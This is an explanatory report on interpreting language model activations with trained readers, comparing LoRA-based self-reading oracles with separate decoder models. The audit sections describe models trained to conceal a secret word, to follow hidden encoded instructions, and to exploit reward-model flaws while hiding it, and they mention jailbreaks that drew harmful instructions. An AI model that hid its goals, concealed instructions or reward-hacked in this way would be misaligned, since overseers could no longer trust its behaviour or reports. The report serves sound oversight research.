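# Self-reading LoRA adapters and separate decoder models for interpreting activations

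## What is being compared?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are its activations, and people cannot read them directly. Since 2024, researchers have been building systems in which a language model takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as what a text was about or which secret word a model is hinting at. This report calls the model that produced the activations the target model and the model that answers the questions the reader.

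The model that interprets the activations can be the target model itself with a small trained add-on called a LoRA adapter (self-reading), or a different model, which may be larger or come from another developer (separate decoding). The published systems do not divide cleanly into these two designs.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (4,096 in Llama-3-8B, a small open model). The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

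Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) This running sum is the residual stream. The survey takes the picture of it as a shared channel, which every module reads from and writes to, from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation, as this line of research mostly uses the word, is a snapshot of the residual stream: the vector at one token after one layer.

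By then, attention has carried information forward from earlier tokens, so a snapshot at a single token can contain a lot of information about the text before it. That information also changes from layer to layer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers of a model. They got Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

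### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Activations differ for every text, but the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices that transform activations, change only during training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a second model as large as the first.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and freeze it. Next to it put two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the layer now computes

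$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. (In practice a constant, $\alpha/r$, scales the second term.) For a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank of 32, that makes about 262,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, a factor of 64. The bet is that the change a new task requires is simple even where the matrix is not. On GPT-3, whose full rank goes up to 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

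$B$ starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model computes exactly what the original computes. Training leaves $W_0$ unchanged, so removing $BA$ restores the original model. One stored set of weights can therefore serve as the target with the adapter off and as the reader with the adapter on.

### How models came to read activations

The older way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a sentence is positive. A probe needs labelled examples and can only choose among answers fixed beforehand. In early 2024, two groups tried to get open-ended answers without any training, by relying on a language model's existing ability to describe its input.

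Ghandeharioun and colleagues posted Patchscopes in January 2024. The method runs the target on some text and saves an activation, then starts a second run on a different prompt that contains a placeholder token. At a chosen layer of the second run, it replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation, and the run then continues and generates text. The second prompt sets the question about the activation. It might be "Tell me facts about X", with X as the placeholder, or a string of words each repeated after an arrow, which makes the model more likely to name whatever the placeholder now represents. On twelve tasks of extracting facts and common-sense attributes, Patchscopes beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

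The second run could also use a different model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues allowed for a function $f$ that converts the activation before it goes in. This function can leave the vector unchanged when both runs use the same model, but it has to be a learned translation map when the models differ. They used the larger Vicuna 13B to read Vicuna 7B, so their early work already included both self-reading and reading by a separate model.

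*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, March 2024) describes a closely related method that uses one model, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, both to produce the activations and to interpret them. It prompts the model to summarise a message made up of five placeholders, all overwritten with the same activation at layer 3. In a text-based game world, the summaries recovered 60 to 80% of the information about the state of objects, roughly as much as a probe trained on 100 examples.

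Chen and colleagues also encountered a problem that the field still faces. A language model tends to finish a sentence it has begun. If it outputs "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained all of that, or only the mountain, with the model supplying the rest from its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). They addressed this by scoring each output word by how much its probability dropped when they removed the activation.

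Chen and colleagues supposed that a model's early layer would be able to interpret a vector from its middle layers, since all layers add to the same residual stream and so ought to share a format. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt disagreed in *LatentQA* (December 2024). They argued that activations differ in distribution from the embeddings a model normally receives, that this makes training-free methods brittle, and that the model reading the activations should be trained to handle the difference.

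Pan and colleagues built their training data from role-play. A prompt might tell the target "Imagine you are a pirate" and then ask the colour of the sky. The reader received the target's activations and a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and was trained to predict the right answer, "Like a pirate". In part of the data, they withheld the activations of the instruction itself. The reader then had to infer the persona from the activations of the question about the sky, which the instruction had influenced through attention. They took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them at layer 0 of the reader, the combination that had done best in a sweep.

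The trained reader averaged 70% on six kinds of factual question about a named subject, against 32% for Patchscopes on the same model. Linear probes averaged 38% and did best on one of the six, the position an athlete plays, but their figures come from the Patchscopes experiments on older models and are not strictly comparable. On a second test, identifying the famous person a hidden instruction had told the target model to impersonate, the trained reader beat SelfIE by at least 76 percentage points.

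Later work has mostly supported Pan and colleagues. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that a fresh copy of the target model, given an activation in place of a token's embedding, produced nonsensical explanations until they trained it. Patchscopes and SelfIE now appear in papers mainly as baselines, and they score low. In the comparison on Qwen3-4B in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), their answers overlapped with the reference answers about a third as much as the weakest trained reader's did.

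### Four questions that separate the designs

Four trained systems recur in this literature. The first is LatentQA, which *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends to a wider mix of training tasks. Natural language autoencoders pair a reader that describes an activation with a second model trained to rebuild the activation from the description. Universal Activation Verbalizer fits one decoder to several target models using translation maps. Four simpler questions reveal differences between these systems that the labels "self" and "separate" hide.

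A reader built as a LoRA adapter can share the target model's stored weights, so only the adapter takes extra storage. A reader with its own complete set of weights has to be loaded into memory as a second model.

*Did the reader start from the target's weights?* This is a separate question from how much storage the reader needs. A reader that begins as a full copy of the target and then has all its weights trained takes up as much storage as an unrelated model of the same size, but it starts with everything the target learned. A reader can also start from weights that are close to the target's but not identical. Karvonen and colleagues train an oracle on activations from a standard chat model, then use it on fine-tuned variants of that model without further training. The oracle and the variants share a starting point, but the variants' weights have changed in ways the oracle's have not.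 Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tend to start the readers for their largest models from an earlier training snapshot of the target.

The methods differ in what training changes. Patchscopes within one model trains nothing, while other methods train a low-rank adapter, a whole model, or a translation map with or without changes to the decoder behind it. The first two are closely related. Because the adapter's matrix $B$ starts at zero, an Activation Oracle before its first training step is the target model reading an injected vector. Karvonen and colleagues describe Patchscopes as an untrained oracle with the original weights.

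All four systems read an activation in a later run than the one that produced it. The target processes its text, someone saves the vectors, and a new run begins with those vectors and a prompt. Reading within the same run would be more like stopping a conversation to ask the model what it was just doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such a question lets the model go back over the entire conversation and draw new conclusions, and that it relies on the model to report honestly. With a later run, Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, nothing more from the original text can enter after the transfer, though the reader may still add material of its own. This has some bearing on whether self-reading should be called introspection, since even a reader with the target's exact weights reads a saved record of another run.

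| Design | Shares the target's stored weights? | Started from the target's weights? | What training changes | When it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Can, apart from the adapter | Yes | A LoRA adapter of rank 32 | Later run |
| Activation Oracles | Can, apart from the adapter; with a fine-tuned target, only the common base | Yes, or from the target's base model | A LoRA adapter | Later run |
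| Natural language autoencoders | No, the reader is a second full model | Yes, or from an earlier snapshot | The copy, along with the model that rebuilds activations | Later run |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Usually not | Usually not | A translation map for each target and layer, plus a LoRA adapter on the decoder that later targets can reuse | Later run, from saved activations |

The word "usually" in the last row allows for set-ups that fit both categories. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes some in which Qwen3-4B is both the target and the decoder. These count as self-reading because the model is the same, but they are built like a separate decoder because the activation passes through a learned translation map before the decoder receives it.

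### When "another model" is the same model

The papers' vocabulary is a poor guide to these differences. In their opening figure, Karvonen and colleagues present the oracle as "another model" that exposes what a suspect model is hiding, but their introduction describes the same line of work as language models answering questions about "their own activations". Both descriptions have a basis. The oracle behaves differently from the target, which in the secret-word example is a fine-tuned variant, but the oracle is also the target's base model plus an adapter. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) refers to the activations of "the original LLM", which at least indicates that the oracle is derived from that model.

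Papers describe LatentQA in even more ways. Pan and colleagues call their decoder a copy of the target, but they report in the appendix that they trained it as a LoRA adapter, so, like the Activation Oracles, it doesn't require storing a second full set of weights. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version introduces *LatentQA* as a more expressive kind of probe, while *Universal Activation Verbalizer* classifies it as self-explanation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), by Millicent Li and colleagues, calls the target $\mathcal{M}_1$ and the reader $\mathcal{M}_2$ throughout, and the two may or may not be different models.

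Patchscopes may also confuse anyone who consults the original papers, because it calls the model under study the "source model" and the reader model the "target model".

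## How does a model read its own activations through a low-rank adapter?

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a chat model to play Taboo, so that it gives hints about a secret word (such as "tree") but never writes it. An auditor can look for the word by asking an Activation Oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues build by adding a LoRA adapter to the same chat model. The procedure takes two runs.

### One query, step by step

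In the first run, the oracle's adapter is off. The auditor gives the Taboo model a prompt, for example "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and saves the residual-stream vector at one or more tokens after a chosen layer, by default the middle one. The Taboo model is the chat model plus a small adapter of its own, so it shares every weight with the oracle except those in their two adapters (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*).

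The auditor then writes a second prompt, which contains a placeholder token for each saved vector and none of the text from the first run. If three vectors were saved from layer 18, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the secret word in this text?" The first three question marks are the placeholders.

For the second run, the auditor switches to the oracle's adapter. The model processes the new prompt normally as far as layer 1 (counting starts at zero, so two layers have run). There, a few lines of code change the vector at each placeholder. If $h$ is the vector that the oracle has computed at that position and $v$ is the saved activation, the new vector is

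$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Take vectors of only two numbers, with $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (-40, 30)$, which has length 50. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Multiplying by 5 gives $(-4, 3)$, and adding $h$ gives $h' = (-1, 7)$. The run then continues through the remaining layers. Attention carries information from the placeholders to later tokens, and the model generates an answer one token at a time, as it would for any prompt.

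The result would be the same for $v = (-400, 300)$, because the formula keeps only the direction of the saved activation. This loses any information in the activation's length, but it lets one oracle take vectors from layers with different typical lengths, or even the difference between two activations, without anyone tuning the scale.

In the earlier LatentQA, Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations' length grew 20-fold over training with injection at layer 0 and 100,000-fold at layer 1. With the formula above, $h'$ is at most twice as long as $h$, whatever the saved vector is. Karvonen and colleagues still used replacement, with a fixed scale and at layer 0, in an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that on Qwen3-8B every run that replaced the embedding did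 significantly worse than runs that added to it, but this was not a controlled comparison. It also recommends doubling the added vector, which hardly changed the overall results but raised a score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

### What the adapter learns from

Each training example consists of some activations, a question about them and a known answer. Training makes that answer more likely by changing only the adapter, which has rank 64 and covers all the linear layers. Karvonen and colleagues compute the activations during training rather than storing them in advance. For each example, they run the text through the model with the adapter off, then switch it back on to train.

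They use about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which 12 tokens came before this? | The 12 tokens |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? | Yes |
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |

Predicting nearby text needs no labels because the answers are already in the document. Karvonen and colleagues take half of this text from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Their classification questions come from seven existing datasets on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. For the system-prompt questions, they use Pan and colleagues' role-play data. They take activations in equal shares from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model.

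Varied training data helps. With 400,000 examples in total, a mixture that was 60% nearby-text prediction beat one with only classification and system-prompt questions on most measures. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

The quality of the questions matters too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that many of the role-play questions ask for details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, which teaches an oracle to guess. Its replacement questions come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which splits a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. The answer should not be evident from the text of the first part, but could plausibly be read from its activations. This change alone raised the score on a new benchmark, where zero is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, text written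 by the target itself, and the stronger injection raised it to 0.435. The paper still calls the capability gains marginal and puts more weight on the answers being less vague and easier to work with.

An oracle trained only on the original chat model's activations can read a fine-tuned version, which is what an auditor needs, better than an oracle trained on fine-tuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained one oracle on the original model's activations and others on the activations of the fine-tuned copies. On copies trained purely on giving hints, the oracle from the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

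A probe could still find the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. The adapter probably learned to disregard the secret because it left a trace throughout the training activations while the correct answers were about other things. All the oracles did worse at reading models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the gaps were smaller on those models. Still, the result favours training on the unmodified model, at least where one exists.

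### Why a vector from layer 20 works at layer 1

In an ordinary run, the activations at layer 1 are the result of very little computation. A vector from layer 20 contains the results of many more steps, and the model's original training never included such a vector at layer 1.

Injecting a vector at layer 1 may work partly because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so much of the vector can remain when it reaches the later layers that normally handle such vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose this explanation for their natural language autoencoders, which work best when the injected vector has a much larger norm than a normal token embedding. They suggest that such a large vector passes through the early layers relatively undisturbed, but they have not studied the mechanism carefully.

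*Building Better Activation Oracles* adds a reason to inject slightly later than the embedding. The direction of the residual stream changes sharply at the start of the model and then only gradually from layer to layer, so a mid-layer vector should fit better after that first change. The evidence is mixed. For Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues found that injecting at layer 0 instead of layer 1 lowered results on three auditing tasks by 1 to 11%. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the choice did not significantly change the training loss.

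The model has to learn to read the vector during training. The adapter can adjust the early layers to pass the vector on and the later layers to use it, and the layer number in the prompt indicates what kind of vector it is. This ability extends somewhat beyond the layers in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also classified text well from activations at 33% and 66% depth, but did much worse at 0% and 10%, where the activations also contain less information to read.

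One comparison suggests that a trained adapter can remove the mismatch almost entirely. *Oracle Lens*, a set of rank-16 adapters for the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, turns an activation from layer 44 into a list of phrases. The score is the share of the variation in held-out activations that the phrases account for, with a ceiling of 0.483. A version that added the vector at layer 44 scored 0.183, and a version that overwrote the placeholder with it at layer 1 scored 0.188. The difference means little, because doubling the first version's training data changed its score by about as much. But the second version should have done clearly worse if early injection were a serious obstacle.

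Some newer oracles avoid the mismatch. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe from Choi and colleagues that puts activations from each layer of the target into the corresponding layer of the oracle. In all these versions, the reader's later layers can use the vectors because those layers are the target's own, with small changes.

### How well it works in audits

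Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with known secrets so they could check the answers. Three of the four tests came from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who had tried other tools on the same models.

The first test, Taboo, used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each hiding a different word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which reads intermediate vectors as predictions of the next token. In the second test, Llama-3.3-70B received an extra instruction in encoded form, which it had learned to follow without revealing. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The third test was to identify the gender a model had learned to assume for its user, and the oracle again beat the earlier interpretability tools.

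These comparisons leave out methods that use only the model's text. The oracle beat the best of those methods on Taboo and user gender, but not on the encoded instructions, because prompting could get the model to reveal the secret, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI developer where several of the authors work.

For the fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An AI agent read ten such descriptions, questioned the models and submitted a guess about the fine-tuning. The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic, and an earlier method designed for such differences had the same average.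 A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six showed much misbehaviour outside its topic, so the agent had little more to find. Notably, the oracle had never trained on differences between activations and needed no tuning to read them.

Accuracy on Taboo varies with the oracle and the activations it receives, so the 21% is not a general measure of how well oracles read activations. That result used activations from the whole prompt. With the same input, an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4%, but it scored 21.6% with a single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Torrielli and colleagues ran the same game with four oracles on models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and got accuracies from 17% to 65%. On Qwen3.6-27B, activations from 50% depth gave 6%, and those from 75% depth gave 41%. An auditor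 who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find the best setting.

Open-ended use has been harder. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on new tasks and classified 49% of the answers as vague or generic. When they asked for the result of an arithmetic problem before the target had written it, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true result was −8,369. The oracle was better at detecting a change in the target. When they shifted the target's activations slightly towards "pirate", it detected the shift before the target's text visibly changed.

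Some of the failures come from how the oracle states its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether the original oracle could tell when the target was flattering its user. The oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a flattering case than for an honest one 83% of the time.

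Torrielli and colleagues found something similar in Taboo. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly, instead of letting the oracle write freely, raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for some. Where no list of candidates exists, they recommend asking the same question 20 times and using the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence doesn't help, and on Qwen3.6-27B its ratings averaged higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

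### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has those for the contents of an activation in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each description against the activation itself. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models, a reader and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The target stays frozen and supplies the activations. The reader receives one activation in place of a token's embedding, along with instructions that never change, so no question steers its answer. It writes a few short paragraphs about the activation, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of what the activation contained.

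With $h$ for the original activation, $\hat h$ for the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ for the average activation, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 first writes summaries of short pieces of text. The reader learns to produce each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse, which brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Both are then trained further with reinforcement learning. The reader writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. By the end of training, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

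This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

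They also tested whether editing a description could change what the target does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the target's own activation. The model then ended its couplet with a rhyme that fitted the mouse about half the time.

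Individual claims are much less reliable than these results might suggest. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a high FVE doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is correct.

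The method has nevertheless helped in an audit. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find this motive behind a set of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% without them, in both cases without seeing the data that had implanted the motive. The choice of layer was critical, since a reader trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only individual habits.

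This reader started from the altered model and was trained on its activations, much like the oracles that failed for Bersia and Gaintseva. Its different training objective may explain why it could still reveal the secret. Reconstruction rewards a reader for mentioning anything that helps identify the activation, while an oracle learns only to answer the questions in its training set.

The reconstructor copies only the target's layers up to the one under study and adds a small learned output map. Training changes both copies, so neither ends up sharing any stored weights with the target. Full copies are optional. *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, a community version for Qwen3.6-27B, uses LoRA adapters on both models for reinforcement learning. It still doesn't share the target's stored weights directly, because it first merges the reader's earlier adapter into the weights.

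### Putting a bottleneck before the reader

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to trace by compressing the activation before the reader receives it. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which they call concepts. It measures how strongly an activation $a$ points along each one, keeps the 16 highest values, sets the others to zero, and builds a new vector from what is left:

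$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The reader receives $a'$ and a question, but never $a$. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. A separate automated procedure writes a short description of each concept, based on the texts that activate it most.

The reader is the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights unchanged and a LoRA adapter added. The only other new part is the encoder, whose two matrices contain about 268 million parameters, roughly 3% of the target's total.

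Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and the adapter together on web text. The target processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the target's layer-15 activations at the last 16, and the reader predicts the next 16 tokens. They then freeze the encoder and train the adapter on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

On two user attributes left out of training, gender and age, the compressed version did about as well as a LatentQA reader that received the whole activation, if the first stage used at least 36 million tokens. Results on harder tasks were mixed. Huang and colleagues used several jailbreaks to get the target to give dangerous instructions, then tested whether each reader could predict what the target would do. When the request was hidden in a story about a dream, the compressed version was right 50% of the time and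 every other method less than 30%. When the request was hidden in a more elaborate word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the reader's success rate.

An auditor can also check the reader's answers against the concepts, though some checks are stronger than others. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. The reader, asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests, whether or not the reader mentioned liability. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events.

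In a second, more convincing case, Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what Llama's activations represented besides numbers, the reader mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had traced these errors to neurons that respond to dates and shown that suppressing those neurons corrects the answer.

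## Why can a different model not simply read another model's activations?

Suppose someone takes an activation from Llama-3-8B and injects it into Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from another developer, instead of into a reader built from Llama-3-8B. Several things go wrong, and some are much easier to fix than others.

### Width, scale and tokens

Llama-3-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses vectors of 3,584, so a Llama vector doesn't fit into Qwen. A matrix with 3,584 rows and 4,096 columns would convert it to the right size, but the matrix's entries have to be determined somehow. The models also have different numbers of layers, 32 and 28, so it isn't obvious which layers correspond. A common choice is to match relative depth, for example layer 16 of 32 with layer 14 of 28.

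Activations also differ in scale between models, both in overall size and in how much each number varies from text to text. Overall size is easy to deal with, and the injection formula for Activation Oracles discards it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) also standardises each number separately and removes the correlations between them before connecting two models.

Two models' activations on the same text are hard to compare when their tokenizers split the text into different tokens. If one tokenizer splits "unreadable" into "un" and "readable" and the other into "unread" and "able", the vector at "un" has no exact counterpart. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the next one to end. This would match "un" with "unread", whose vector reflects four more letters.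 Kim and colleagues use only positions where every model has a token ending, which in this word means the last letter. How much this matters depends on the pair of models. The tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 agree on about 93% of tokens, but those of Qwen and Gemma 3 agree on only 23%.

A reader could get past all of these obstacles and still fail, because the numbers in the two models' vectors mean different things.

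### Training does not fix the coordinates

A toy model might have a residual stream of only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about animals and the second how much it is about food. A sentence about a horse at the vet gives $(3, 1)$, and a sentence about ordering pizza gives $(0, 2)$. To score "stable" as the next word, the model multiplies the two numbers by the weights $(1, -1)$ and adds the results. The horse sentence scores $3 - 1 = 2$.

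Now rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The horse sentence gives $(-1, 3)$ and the pizza sentence gives $(-2, 0)$. Rotate the weights for "stable" in the same way, from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The horse sentence now scores $-1 + 3 = 2$, exactly as before. This works for every text and every word, because for any rotation $R$, weights $u$ and activation $h$,

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rh) = u\cdot h.$$

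The two models behave identically, and the training loss, which depends only on the outputs, doesn't favour either of them.

A reader built for the old coordinates still reads the first number as animals and the second as food. It would read $(-1, 3)$, the horse sentence, as strongly about food and slightly the opposite of animals, and $(-2, 0)$, the pizza sentence, as having nothing to do with food. It misreads every vector except zero, because a 90-degree rotation changes the direction of all the others.

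A real transformer has the same freedom in thousands of dimensions. You could apply one rotation to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, and get a model with the same behaviour. (In Llama-style models, you would first move the fixed multipliers from the rescaling steps between layers into the next matrix. The rescaling then depends only on a vector's length, which rotation preserves.) There is therefore no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same coordinates. A fine-tuned variant usually keeps most of the coordinates of the model it started from, which is why an oracle trained on a chat model can read the activations of a Taboo version of it.

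### Recovering the coordinates from paired activations

Someone who can run both models on the same texts can work out how their coordinates are related. In the example, call the rotated model A and the original model B. The reader needs a matrix $W$ that turns A's vectors into B's. From the pizza sentence, $W$ must send $(-2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, so its first column is $(0, -1)$. From the horse sentence, it must send $(-1, 3)$ to $(3, 1)$, which makes its second column $(1, 0)$:

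$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ is a 90-degree rotation in the opposite direction, and it also works for texts that weren't used to find it. If a sentence about feeding horses gives $(-4, 2)$ in the rotated model, $W$ turns it into $(2, 4)$, which the old reader correctly interprets as some animals and more food.

Two real models never match this neatly, because they also learn somewhat different things. The usual approach is to collect many more pairs than necessary and choose the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

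$$\min_W \sum_x \|W h_A(x) - h_B(x)\|^2.$$

Here $x$ runs over the shared texts, and $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the two models' activations on each. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar formula to compare language models trained on the board game Othello. Many versions also add a constant vector $b$, which makes the map affine. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), $W$ rotates and scales the activations, and $b$ corrects for the difference between the two models' average activations.

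Fitting such a map doesn't require training a neural network, because the formula has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_x h_B h_A^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_x h_A h_A^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The small number $\lambda$ penalises large entries in $W$ and keeps the calculation stable. A map from Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B has about 14.7 million entries, so fitting it takes a lot of data. Gorbett and Jana fitted theirs on 1.55 million pairs of vectors from 4,000 exam questions.

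The matrix can also be restricted to rotations and reflections, as in the toy example. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) does this for the word embeddings of GPT-2 and a small model trained only on French. The mapped French word landed closest to its English translation for 69% of the word pairs held out from the fit. The same procedure reached only 25% for an English model that had failed to learn grammar, though it had trained on 71 times as many tokens as the French model. How well each model had learned its language evidently mattered more than whether the two models shared one.

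### A direct test with Llama and Ministral

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* includes an experiment without such a map. Millicent Li and colleagues used the LatentQA method to train two readers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the same Llama model and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a similar-sized model from Mistral. They then asked both readers the six kinds of factual question from Pan and colleagues' tests and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected word.

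| Question | Llama reader, average over layers 1–15 | Llama reader, layer 15 | Ministral reader, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

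The paper compares the first and last columns, which are not exactly comparable, but the Llama reader's results at layer 15 alone are similar. The Ministral reader wrote fluent but mostly wrong answers. When the text was about paella and the Balearic Islands, it said the dish came from Japan.

Both models use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the Llama vectors could be inserted into Ministral unchanged. Without a map to translate between the two models' coordinates, the reader had to learn the change of coordinates during training, as well as how to answer the questions. LatentQA's low-rank adapter may be poorly suited to learning that change. A matrix $M$ in the reader that expects Ministral's coordinates would have to become $MW$ to accept Llama's, where $W$ converts Llama's coordinates to Ministral's. The difference, $M(W - I)$, generally has a rank in the thousands, while the adapter's rank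 is 32.

Li and colleagues also reused the training settings for Llama and tried only one layer. They acknowledge that inadequate training may explain the result and don't conclude that reading across model families is impossible. The Ministral reader did learn something, because it adequately answered role-play questions like those in its training data. For example, for a persona that used metaphors from art and design, it described a creative and artistic manner with a focus on patterns. The six fact tasks were unlike anything in its training data.

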